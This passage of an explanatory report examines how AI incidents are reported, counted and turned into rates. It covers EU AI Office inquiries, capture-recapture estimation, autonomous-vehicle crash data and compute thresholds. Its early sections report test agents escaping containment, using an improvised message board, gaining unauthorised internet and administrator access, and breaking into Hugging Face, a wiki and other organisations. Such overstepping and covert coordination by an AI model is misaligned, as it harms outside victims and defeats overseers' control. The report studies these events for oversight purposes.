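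Even the status of the Hugging Face report is uncertain. Fischer and Presta describe it as an incident report to the AI Office, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, refers to documents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily. Anyone counting reports under Article 55 would have to decide whether to include a document that a company sent without accepting a duty to send it.

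### Has the Commission opened a formal investigation?

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

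Several earlier accounts suggest otherwise. Fischer and Presta wrote that the AI Office had "opened an investigation" into the Hugging Face breach. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" both companies, and The Brussels Times used the same word about the wiki. Officials were asking questions, but the Commission's statement is the better guide to whether formal proceedings had begun.

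Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, disclosed the requests in October. They covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the AI Office had judged the companies' earlier documents insufficient. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

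Formal proceedings might settle some of the legal questions. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models were being tested when they broke into other organisations. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might treat the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but that legal experts doubt the Act covers that.

### Incidents that the developer did not detect

A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and in three of the five cases the discovery depended at least partly on outsiders. TNW reports that none of the monitoring in place caught the takeover of the German wiki. It also says, citing Reuters, that OpenAI's leaders knew about the takeover weeks before the company said anything publicly. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI learned of the takeover some time after it began.

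Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems before OpenAI realised its agents were involved. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company says this activity was not part of the attack. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face passwords or keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and that it had come across OpenAI's server name in its own investigation.

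Hugging Face had a security team that could detect the attack, and the company chose to publish what it found. An organisation without such a team might have missed the attack, and OpenAI would then have had nothing to compare its files with.

Anthropic might not have found its three cases without a competitor's disclosure. Guru testified that the company went back to its logs because of what had happened at OpenAI. The logs already contained the evidence, but apparently nobody had searched them for this kind of behaviour. Any annual figure would have depended on whether Anthropic did that search.

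### Warnings that staff treated as something else

OpenAI noticed several warning signs well before the breach. Its technical report gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and instances of internet access that OpenAI did not allow.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
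- On 5 July, after a server had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the server offline and the next day reported the software flaw to the company that makes it.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The agents were back on the internet the following day.

Staff detected a problem three times in six weeks, but treated it as test behaviour or as an ordinary security fault. The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on them.

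OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, so the responders might have seen an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working. The company acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that with hindsight it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

None of these earlier events would have been a critical safety incident in California unless it met all the conditions for deception. Yet agents had repeatedly escaped OpenAI's limits, and the public learned of the earlier escapes only when the company published its technical report on 26 August, three months after staff first noticed one. A statistician who received a report of only the July breach would see one sudden failure instead of a problem that had grown for two months.

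Many other incidents have become public through research. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions. These cases may be very useful to researchers, but an official count would not include any that the developer had not also reported to an authority.

### Waiting for the internal investigation to finish

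OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach to tell the Australian government. It has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. A month would have exceeded every deadline in the European Code and the American state laws if those deadlines had applied from the day of discovery.

Companies have some good reasons to wait before reporting an incident. Early accounts are often incomplete, and a false alarm could worry a service's users. A week after first announcing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

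However, the Hugging Face case shows that OpenAI could disclose preliminary findings quickly. It informed Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and announced its role the next day. Hugging Face had already published its own account and was working with OpenAI on the investigation, so staying silent would have been difficult. In the Medicare case, OpenAI seems to have been under less pressure to disclose.

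Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini incident, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Reporting laws require developers to tell an authority, not the public, so the delay does not show that Google broke one. Google might have told an authority earlier, but the public would have no easy way to find out, since California exempts incident reports from its public records law.

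### Reports sent to the wrong place

When OpenAI contacted the Australian government about Medicare, it emailed a general public inbox. Staff who handle such an inbox presumably deal with many routine questions and might not recognise an urgent security report. OpenAI's delay was a month if measured by the date of the email, but the people able to secure the portal may have learned of the breach later.

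A developer can also report an incident to someone able to act on it without the incident entering any count. After the Hugging Face breach, KQED reported that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI also told Hugging Face and the maker of the flawed software. Anthropic notified the three organisations that its models had broken into. These steps were sensible and probably more urgent than reporting for statistical purposes. But police investigating a hack have no particular reason to tell the office that compiles AI incident figures.

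### What the developers say and have promised

Both companies stress that the incidents happened in tests, not in products that customers use. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards because it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. Anthropic told California legislators that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the intrusions. If these explanations are right, the incidents are weak evidence of how often customers' agents attack other organisations. They still involved real victims who had not agreed to take part in a test.

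OpenAI disclosed far more about the Hugging Face breach than any law required. It published a technical report with a detailed timeline and let the METR and Redwood researchers work on its premises for six days. The researchers stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The agreement also significantly limited what the researchers could study. They examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although staff had seen unusual activity in May. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and responded. They could therefore explain the agents' behaviour in some detail, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have reported it sooner.

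OpenAI is adding to its incident response plan a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. The procedure will set the severity levels that trigger escalation, name the teams that must respond, and specify who can stop a test. This addresses the problem of staff not knowing how to classify a warning. The published description includes notifying affected parties where appropriate but does not mention regulators.

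After the wiki case became public, OpenAI said that the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. According to TNW, the main question is whether the framework will cover misaligned behaviour that causes no damage. If it does not, OpenAI could follow the framework and still not disclose a case like the wiki one.

When Anthropic found the three intrusions, it stopped its testing, asked an outside group to review them and published a report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI's leaders have also called for a stronger SB 53, Mission Local reports, though they opposed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

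Voluntary promises have some legal force. Merken and Scarcella explain that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, could act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. That might discourage false statements, but a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Arnold and Llerena point out that while disclosure is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI's detailed timeline gave journalists and legislators much of the material they used to criticise the company, and a competitor might conclude that it would be better off publishing less.

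### How many incidents was the Hugging Face breach?

A clerk could record the breach as one incident, because the agents were all trying to solve the same kind of test and shared information. A clerk who counted each outside service separately would record at least five incidents, because the agents used accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI also found a few accounts that agents had used in other evaluations.

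Other events make it harder to say where the incident begins and ends. Agents in the same kind of test compromised one of OpenAI's own servers in late June. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face, but OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July breach. Some of the activity on 19 July involved another unreleased model, which used material the earlier agents had left behind.

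The European Code allows grouped reports, so a single report about July could represent one victim or many. Counting agents instead would give a very different figure, since METR found that about 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

### Why these cases do not give a reporting rate

The share of incidents that developers report cannot be calculated reliably, because the number of reportable incidents is unknown. OpenAI is known to have sent the AI Office reports on two of the five cases in the table, a rate of 40%. If METR's "dozens" of additional cases were 36, and developers had reported none of them, the rate would be 2 in 41, or about 5%. But many of those additional cases may have been too minor to report, and those should not be counted.

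The number of reports is also uncertain, because authorities may hold others that neither they nor the developers have mentioned. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If she could not tell, an outside researcher has little chance of calculating a rate for the state.

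The five cases are also not a random sample. Each became public because a victim, a researcher, a journalist or the developer found it and was willing to talk. The table therefore omits cases that nobody noticed or that a company kept quiet. Three of the five involve OpenAI, possibly because its agents were less well controlled. But OpenAI also had more chances to find incidents, because it attracted unusual attention after July and reviewed records from millions of training and test runs.

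In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and warned that silence from the others did not mean they had no incidents. By the end of November, cases involving Meta and Google had also become public, so a table compiled in July would have recorded zero incidents for both companies.

Anthropic's review comes closest to providing a usable rate because it includes the total number of logs. It found three cases in 141,000 logs, or one in 47,000. But this is the rate at which Anthropic found intrusions in its own test records, not the rate at which developers report them to an authority. It could also be much higher than the rate in properly isolated tests, because someone left a connection open by mistake.

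## How can missed incidents be estimated and counts turned into rates?

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the total number of AI incidents from two incomplete lists by checking how many incidents appear on both. To turn that total into a rate, they must divide it by a measure of how much people use AI.

### Estimating how many incidents are on neither list

The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch some animals, tag and release them, then catch a second group. If a quarter of the second group have tags, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. Researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in a large piece of software, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018).

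Sekar and Deming's *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates* (1949) adapted the method to count births and deaths that officials had failed to register. The All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health, where Sekar taught in the 1940s, describes the technique as a comparison of two systems, such as a sample survey and a civil register. The estimate of 2.55 million American births in 1940 uses the same arithmetic.

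Suppose there were N incidents in a year, of which n1 are on the first list, n2 are on the second and m are on both. The first list contains n1/N of all incidents. If an incident on the second list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the first, the first list should also contain about n1/N of the second list's incidents. That share is m/n2, which anyone with both lists can calculate:

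m / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m

Take an invented year in which a regulator's file contains 40 AI incidents and an independent list contains 30, with 12 incidents on both. The regulator has 12 of the 30 incidents on the independent list, or 40%. Its 40 incidents are therefore probably about 40% of the total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are on neither.

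The answer depends heavily on the 12 shared incidents. With 10 the estimate would be 120, and with 15 it would be 80. For small counts, statisticians often use a correction by Chapman, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end:

(41 × 31 / 13) − 1 ≈ 97

The usual formula gives the estimate a 95% interval of about 65 to 129. If all three counts were ten times larger, the interval would be proportionally much narrower, at about 880 to 1,110. A regulator that receives only a few reports a year could therefore learn little from this method, even if its assumptions held.

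### How the assumptions fail for AI incidents

The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, that every incident has the same chance of entering a given list, that someone can match the records correctly, and that both lists cover the same kind of event. The table shows how far off the estimate in the invented example would be if one of these assumptions failed.

| Problem | Change to the example | Estimate | True number | Error |
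|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous incidents enter both lists | 18 incidents on both lists instead of 12 | 67 | 100 | Too low |
| One list feeds the other | Volunteers copy 10 more incidents from the regulator | 73 | 100 | Too low |
| Missed matches | A clerk recognises only 8 of the 12 shared incidents | 150 | 100 | Too high |
| False matches | A clerk wrongly pairs 4 more records | 75 | 100 | Too low |
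| Duplicates | The independent list has 6 extra entries for incidents the regulator lacks | 120 | 100 | Too high |
| Different definitions | 10 entries on the independent list are not reportable | 100 | 67 | Too high |
| Undetectable incidents | 50 more incidents could not enter either list | 100 | 150 | Too low |

In the example with famous incidents, 20 of the 100 are famous. The regulator hears of 80% of these and 30% of the other 80, or 16 + 24 = 40. The independent list includes 90% of the famous incidents and 15% of the others, or 18 + 12 = 30. On average, 14.4 famous incidents and 3.6 others would be on both lists, for a total of 18. Famous incidents are more likely to appear on each list, which increases the overlap and makes the formula overestimate how complete the lists are.

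A statistician could correct this by making a separate estimate for each group. The estimates are 16 × 18 / 14.4 = 20 for the famous incidents and 24 × 12 / 3.6 = 80 for the others, which add up to the correct total of 100. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) takes a similar approach to deadly incidents at sea, grouping them by period or region, for example. It also estimates the deaths in unrecorded incidents. Estimating the number of people harmed would be useful for AI too, since one incident may harm thousands. But each group would need to contain several shared incidents.

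An incident's appearance on one list can lead to its appearance on the other. A regulator may read about an incident in the press and ask the developer for a report, or a journalist may write about a report that the regulator has published. This increases the number of shared incidents and makes the estimate too low. If developers report some incidents confidentially and keep them out of the press, while journalists mostly uncover incidents that developers have not reported, there will be too few shared incidents and the estimate will be too high.

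The American state reports would be difficult to match to the independent list. Outsiders will see only anonymised summaries, so they could not match individual incidents. Officials could try, but the three state laws do not require reports to name the model. Officials would also have to remove entries from the independent list that fall outside the legal definition, often by judging from a news article whether a model's deception showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

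### A test in which the true number was known

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on AI agents' activity logs. The experiments included a hidden count of every action, so the estimates could be compared with the true number.

In the main experiment, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that passed on the logs. The estimate combined these logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro discarded another 23 runs because of problems with the records. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 90%.

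Without the record of changes, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The two remaining kinds of log had probably lost many of the same actions, because the experiment interrupted both at once. An estimate from two lists of AI incidents that depend on the same newspapers could fail for the same reason.

The interval was also less reliable when Theodoro matched records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier. It contained the true number 89% of the time in one simulated workplace and 40% in another, compared with about 95% in both when exact identifiers were used. A clerk who matches AI incidents by their descriptions could easily mistake two incidents for one, since two chatbots may give similar bad advice in the same week.

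The most worrying failure came in a simulation where the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the record of changes also could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. An office could therefore publish a badly wrong estimate with a narrow margin of error and have no warning of the problem.

A third list helps because statisticians can then allow for dependence between pairs of lists. But they still have to make an assumption about the incidents missing from all three, and they cannot use the data to test that assumption.

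### The public lists of AI incidents

The best-known public lists are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both rely mainly on news articles but collect them differently, as Mengesha and colleagues explain.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers. Most contributors submit an article they happen to have read, though some search for incidents or set up alerts. Human editors then decide whether the article describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI. By spring 2026, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, and its editors had recorded 1,460 incidents. Because 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions, the database could record fewer incidents if a few of the busiest volunteers lost interest.

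The OECD obtains groups of articles about the same event from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The system processes articles within a moving four-day window, so it may count a story that returns to the news after a week as a second incident. It can also count articles about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor and the AIID for American cases of self-harm involving chatbots and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained.

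A third list, AIAAIC, also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It covers "controversies" as well as incidents, and its records have different fields from the AIID's, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Matching the two lists would probably require reading many of the entries.

Incident lists based on press reports are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events with identifiable victims who speak English. Mengesha and colleagues contrast two cases. In the first, an American chatbot's shocking answer spreads on social media, and the company issues a public statement. In the second, a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not widely spoken. Each victim may see only a refused loan, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern. Capture-recapture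 with two press-based lists cannot estimate how many such harms occur, because the harms have almost no chance of appearing on either list.

The self-harm cases show the danger of combining these lists. For 2025, the AIID had six individual cases and the OECD monitor had three. If all three were among the AIID's six, the formula would give a total of 6 × 3 / 3 = 6, which would mean that the AIID had missed none. That would be hard to believe when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. It would be more likely that both lists had picked up the most widely reported deaths.

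Developers' internal records would make a better second list, but companies have reasons to withhold them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls founding the AIID hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own data, but eight years later they mostly have not. McGregor, who still directs the organisation behind the database, blames liability law, because a company that carefully documents harm may have to hand those documents to people suing it. Many companies do keep bug reports and user complaints, which contain some of the same information, but they don't label it as harm.

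### The denominator problem

A rate divides the number of harms by the amount of exposure (the denominator), which nobody has measured for most uses of AI. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) considers this the field's most important unsolved measurement problem.

In medicine, the rate of AI incidents depends heavily on how exposure is measured. Santoro suggests three possible measures for hospitals: model outputs, clinical decisions the model assists, and patient encounters in which it is active. Suppose a hospital records ten harms in a year with 200,000 outputs, 20,000 assisted decisions and 5,000 encounters. The rate is 0.05 per thousand outputs, 0.5 per thousand decisions or 2 per thousand encounters. If the hospital then installs software that produces twice as many outputs for each patient, the first rate will halve even though patients are no safer.

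Counting the companies that use AI doesn't help much either. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

No single exposure would suit all chatbots and agents. These are some candidates:

| Exposure | Harms it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users per month | Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence | Treats heavy and occasional users alike |
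| Conversations | Bad advice | May contain two messages or thousands |
| Conversations on a risky subject | A particular harm, such as encouragement of self-harm | Somebody must classify private conversations |
| Agent tasks | Failures in similar work | May take minutes or days |
| Agent actions | Deletions, unauthorised purchases and break-ins | Logs may omit some actions |
| Agent hours with internet access | Escapes from a developer's controls | A faster agent does more in an hour |

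Actions may be the best denominator for many agent incident rates. Theodoro defines an action as a use of a tool that changes something in the agent's environment or sends data out. But actions are hard to count. In one of Theodoro's experiments, an agent performed 86% of its 1,283 actions through scripts that could each contain many operations. The logs recorded each script as one call, so dividing incidents by logged calls would have greatly overstated the rate per action.

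### An estimated rate for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to calculate a rate for American chatbot users who seek support about suicide or self-harm. They started with OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that percentage to estimates of how many Americans used the main chatbots each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This gave around 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

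They then estimated from OpenAI's tests that the chatbot responded badly in about 60% of conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. Multiplying these shares by the number of conversations gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, even though their share fell from 60% to 33%.

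The increase in use is fairly well supported, but the fall in the rate is less certain. The researchers calculated the harms from the same conversations they used as the denominator, so the rate is just the average share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests. Those tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the share in ordinary use was probably lower. Other companies' chatbots may also have improved more slowly. When the researchers ran simulations to allow for uncertainty, use rose and harm per conversation fell in 59% of them. The trend was unclear in 32%, and both rose in 10%.

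Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure because attackers don't report how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the available data could not establish a trend in either AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### Automated vehicles in California

AI incident rates are easiest to calculate for automated vehicles, because crashes are usually noticeable, companies have to report many of them, and miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure.

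California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test automated vehicles to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the duty to report crashes covered only vehicles with a testing permit. Companies sent the DMV crash data for their commercial vehicles anyway, but the annual mileage reports covered only vehicles in the testing phase.

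Counting vehicles' crashes but not their miles can badly distort a rate. Suppose companies report 90 crashes and 9 million test miles, but don't report commercial miles. The rate appears to be 10 crashes per million miles. If the crashes include those of commercial vehicles that drove another 36 million miles, the true rate is 2 per million. Actual commercial mileage was too large to ignore. Companies logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, while Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025.

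California's DMV adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that require companies to report crashes and total mileage for both test and commercial autonomous vehicles. Companies must also report vehicles that get stuck in traffic and need a person to move them. Before the new rules, the DMV had learned of such cases only from social media and the news, although they had become common. Some provisions will take effect later (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

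### The federal crash reports

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has collected crash reports nationwide from companies named in a standing order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. A crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

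The latest of NHTSA's three amendments to the order took effect on 16 June 2025. Since then, companies have had five days to report crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For vehicles with automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle is towed away. Companies report less serious crashes of vehicles with these systems monthly, but can now leave out many in which another vehicle hit theirs and caused no more than $1,000 of damage. A fall in reports after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules.

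The amendment also reduced duplicates. Previously, several companies might have to report the same crash, but now one report is generally enough unless another company has different information. NHTSA gives related reports a shared incident number, but its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that this number may be missing or wrong if a report lacks details such as the vehicle's identification number. Companies have also sometimes confused the two kinds of system, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the records.

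Comparing manufacturers is risky because their technology differs. Some cars automatically send crash data to their maker, while other makers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. A maker that relies on complaints can fully comply with the order and still report fewer crashes per mile.

Automatic data collection can fail too. In August 2025 NHTSA began an audit of Tesla because the company had reported some crashes several months or more after they happened. Reports were then due one or five days after the company learned of a crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists 123 reports with possible delays. NHTSA also asked Tesla to search customer complaints and warranty claims for crashes it never reported. This search could reveal missing reports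 directly, but it would still miss crashes that Tesla didn't learn about from either the car's data or the customer.

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. By mid-2026, companies had reported 1,352 crashes of automated vehicles in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the California State Assembly. Those totals are not enough to tell which state's vehicles were safest, because they may mostly reflect where companies operate.

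Several organisations asked for changes when NHTSA sought to renew the order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects adding mileage, describing the order as an early-warning mechanism not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can request mileage later if it investigates a company. That may be enough to find a defective car, but it doesn't give researchers a national crash rate.

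Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at an insurance industry institute, had to calculate a crash rate themselves for *Rise of the machines*. They read the descriptions of crashes involving driverless-capable vehicles and judged that only 22% were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. The count for automated vehicles would have been about four and a half times too high if they had compared all the crashes with police records for human drivers. They obtained mileage from Waymo and found that its driverless vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

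This is good evidence about Waymo's vehicles, but it relies on the company's own mileage figures and does not apply to other companies. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every description will become impractical as the number of crashes grows.

### Does the AI Incident Database follow the official crash reports?

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used California's crash reports to test what analysts could learn from the AIID. The researchers divided the history of a type of incident into six phases, including "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". They assigned each month a phase based on the number of incidents and the recent trend, once using the AIID and once using DMV collision reports.

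From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID never recorded more than four automated-vehicle incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded as many as 22 collisions. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, but the DMV series had no month in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance given how often each phase appeared in each series.

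Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 1 if two sets of labels always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The study counts 85 months of overlap, although the dates it gives cover only 74. Based on that 85-month figure, the phases matched in 13 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. Because the AIID had no incidents in 54% of months, the two series could have agreed in at most 46% of months, and kappa could have been at most about 0.40.

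Reporting delays do not seem to explain the poor match. The average delay in the AIID was 170 days, but shifting the series by up to six months in either direction did not produce a statistically significant correlation. Software used to detect changes in the pattern of incidents found three change dates in the AIID and five in the DMV data, with only two in common.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in coverage. The AIID data appear to have included Teslas under human supervision and some incidents outside California, while the DMV reports cover companies with Californian permits. Kappa doesn't measure how many crashes are missing from the AIID. To estimate that, researchers would have to match individual crashes, as in capture-recapture, instead of comparing monthly labels.

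From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles fell. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it could easily have been chance.

In the study, experts then read the AIID reports, excluding Teslas, and used the locations and companies in them to work out when automated vehicles had spread. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the expansion of its competitor Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after a serious crash in October 2023. According to the abstract of *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, expert reading recovered changes that the statistical methods had missed.

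The evidence for this is fairly weak. The closest changes in the DMV data were in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months before the experts' dates for Cruise. The experts also appear to have been the researchers themselves, who knew what the DMV data showed. A better test would give the AIID reports to people who had not seen the official figures.

The experts also assumed that companies rarely make their vehicles less safe, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in mileage. That may be reasonable for automated cars, but the method could detect a growing fleet and still miss a software update that made every car more dangerous.

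## Can the figures stay comparable while AI changes?

Statisticians can compare deaths in 1900 with deaths in 2026 because a death is the same kind of event in both years, even if doctors have since renamed the disease that caused it. Training compute is harder to compare over time because developers have learned to get much more capability out of the same number of arithmetic operations. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 may therefore be far more capable than one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The figure still measures arithmetic correctly, but legislators chose it as a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable for that purpose every year.

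### How fast does a compute threshold age?

Developers test AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Many benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so developers have often tested old and new models on different ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) presents a statistical model that puts the ability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale. Ho and colleagues used it to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can match a result one year later with about a sixth of the compute.

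At that rate, a result that took 10^26 FLOP in December 2024 would take much less two years later:

10^26 / (6 × 6) ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

A model at the American threshold in 2024 would thus have an equally capable successor well below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, lists three lower estimates, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months, or falls roughly 2.8-fold, 4-fold and 3-fold a year. The essay argues that their apparent agreement is misleading, because two of them concern training a model and the third concerns running one. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the 2024 result would still take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, just above the EU threshold.

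*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post about how quickly later models match earlier ones with less compute, gives a much higher estimate. A reader replied that the figure depends on models such as Grok 3 and Llama, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The reader expected that excluding these models would give a result similar to earlier work. The objection seems right for progress at the frontier, but the higher figure might still be relevant to a regulator who wants to know when a small company could match Grok 3.

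These estimates may also be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year, but since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain some of the acceleration, and OpenAI measured the loss only on its own code. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the finished models' measured capabilities have not accelerated by a similar amount.

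### The shift to later training and to use

Developers now get more of a model's capability from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. The faster growth began in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

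Anthropic's version of that index shows how much the later stages of training can add. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's figures, gives almost the same pretraining loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, yet GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o1 142.5. If o1 started from a similar base, Epoch AI's estimate for its later training suggests that its total compute may have been less than 10% higher, so a compute threshold would hardly distinguish between the two models.

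Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when people use it. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer and give a better answer while its training total stays the same. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that developers will use 40% of their AI compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They will use the rest for running models, experiments and other work. These shares are very uncertain, and another forecast they cite puts training at 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028.

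A national series that records only training totals could make a company appear to be doing less when it had only moved its chips to other work. Better data on how developers divide their compute would help. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish this, along with how much of their research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

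### How many models did forecasters expect?

Growth in spending has the opposite effect on coverage, because if developers buy more chips each year, more models should pass a fixed threshold. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many would. They projected that the total supply of AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, and divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017–2023.

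| Models released by the end of the year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The table gives median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The counts are cumulative and include models that neither the EU nor an American state would regulate, such as some available only in China.

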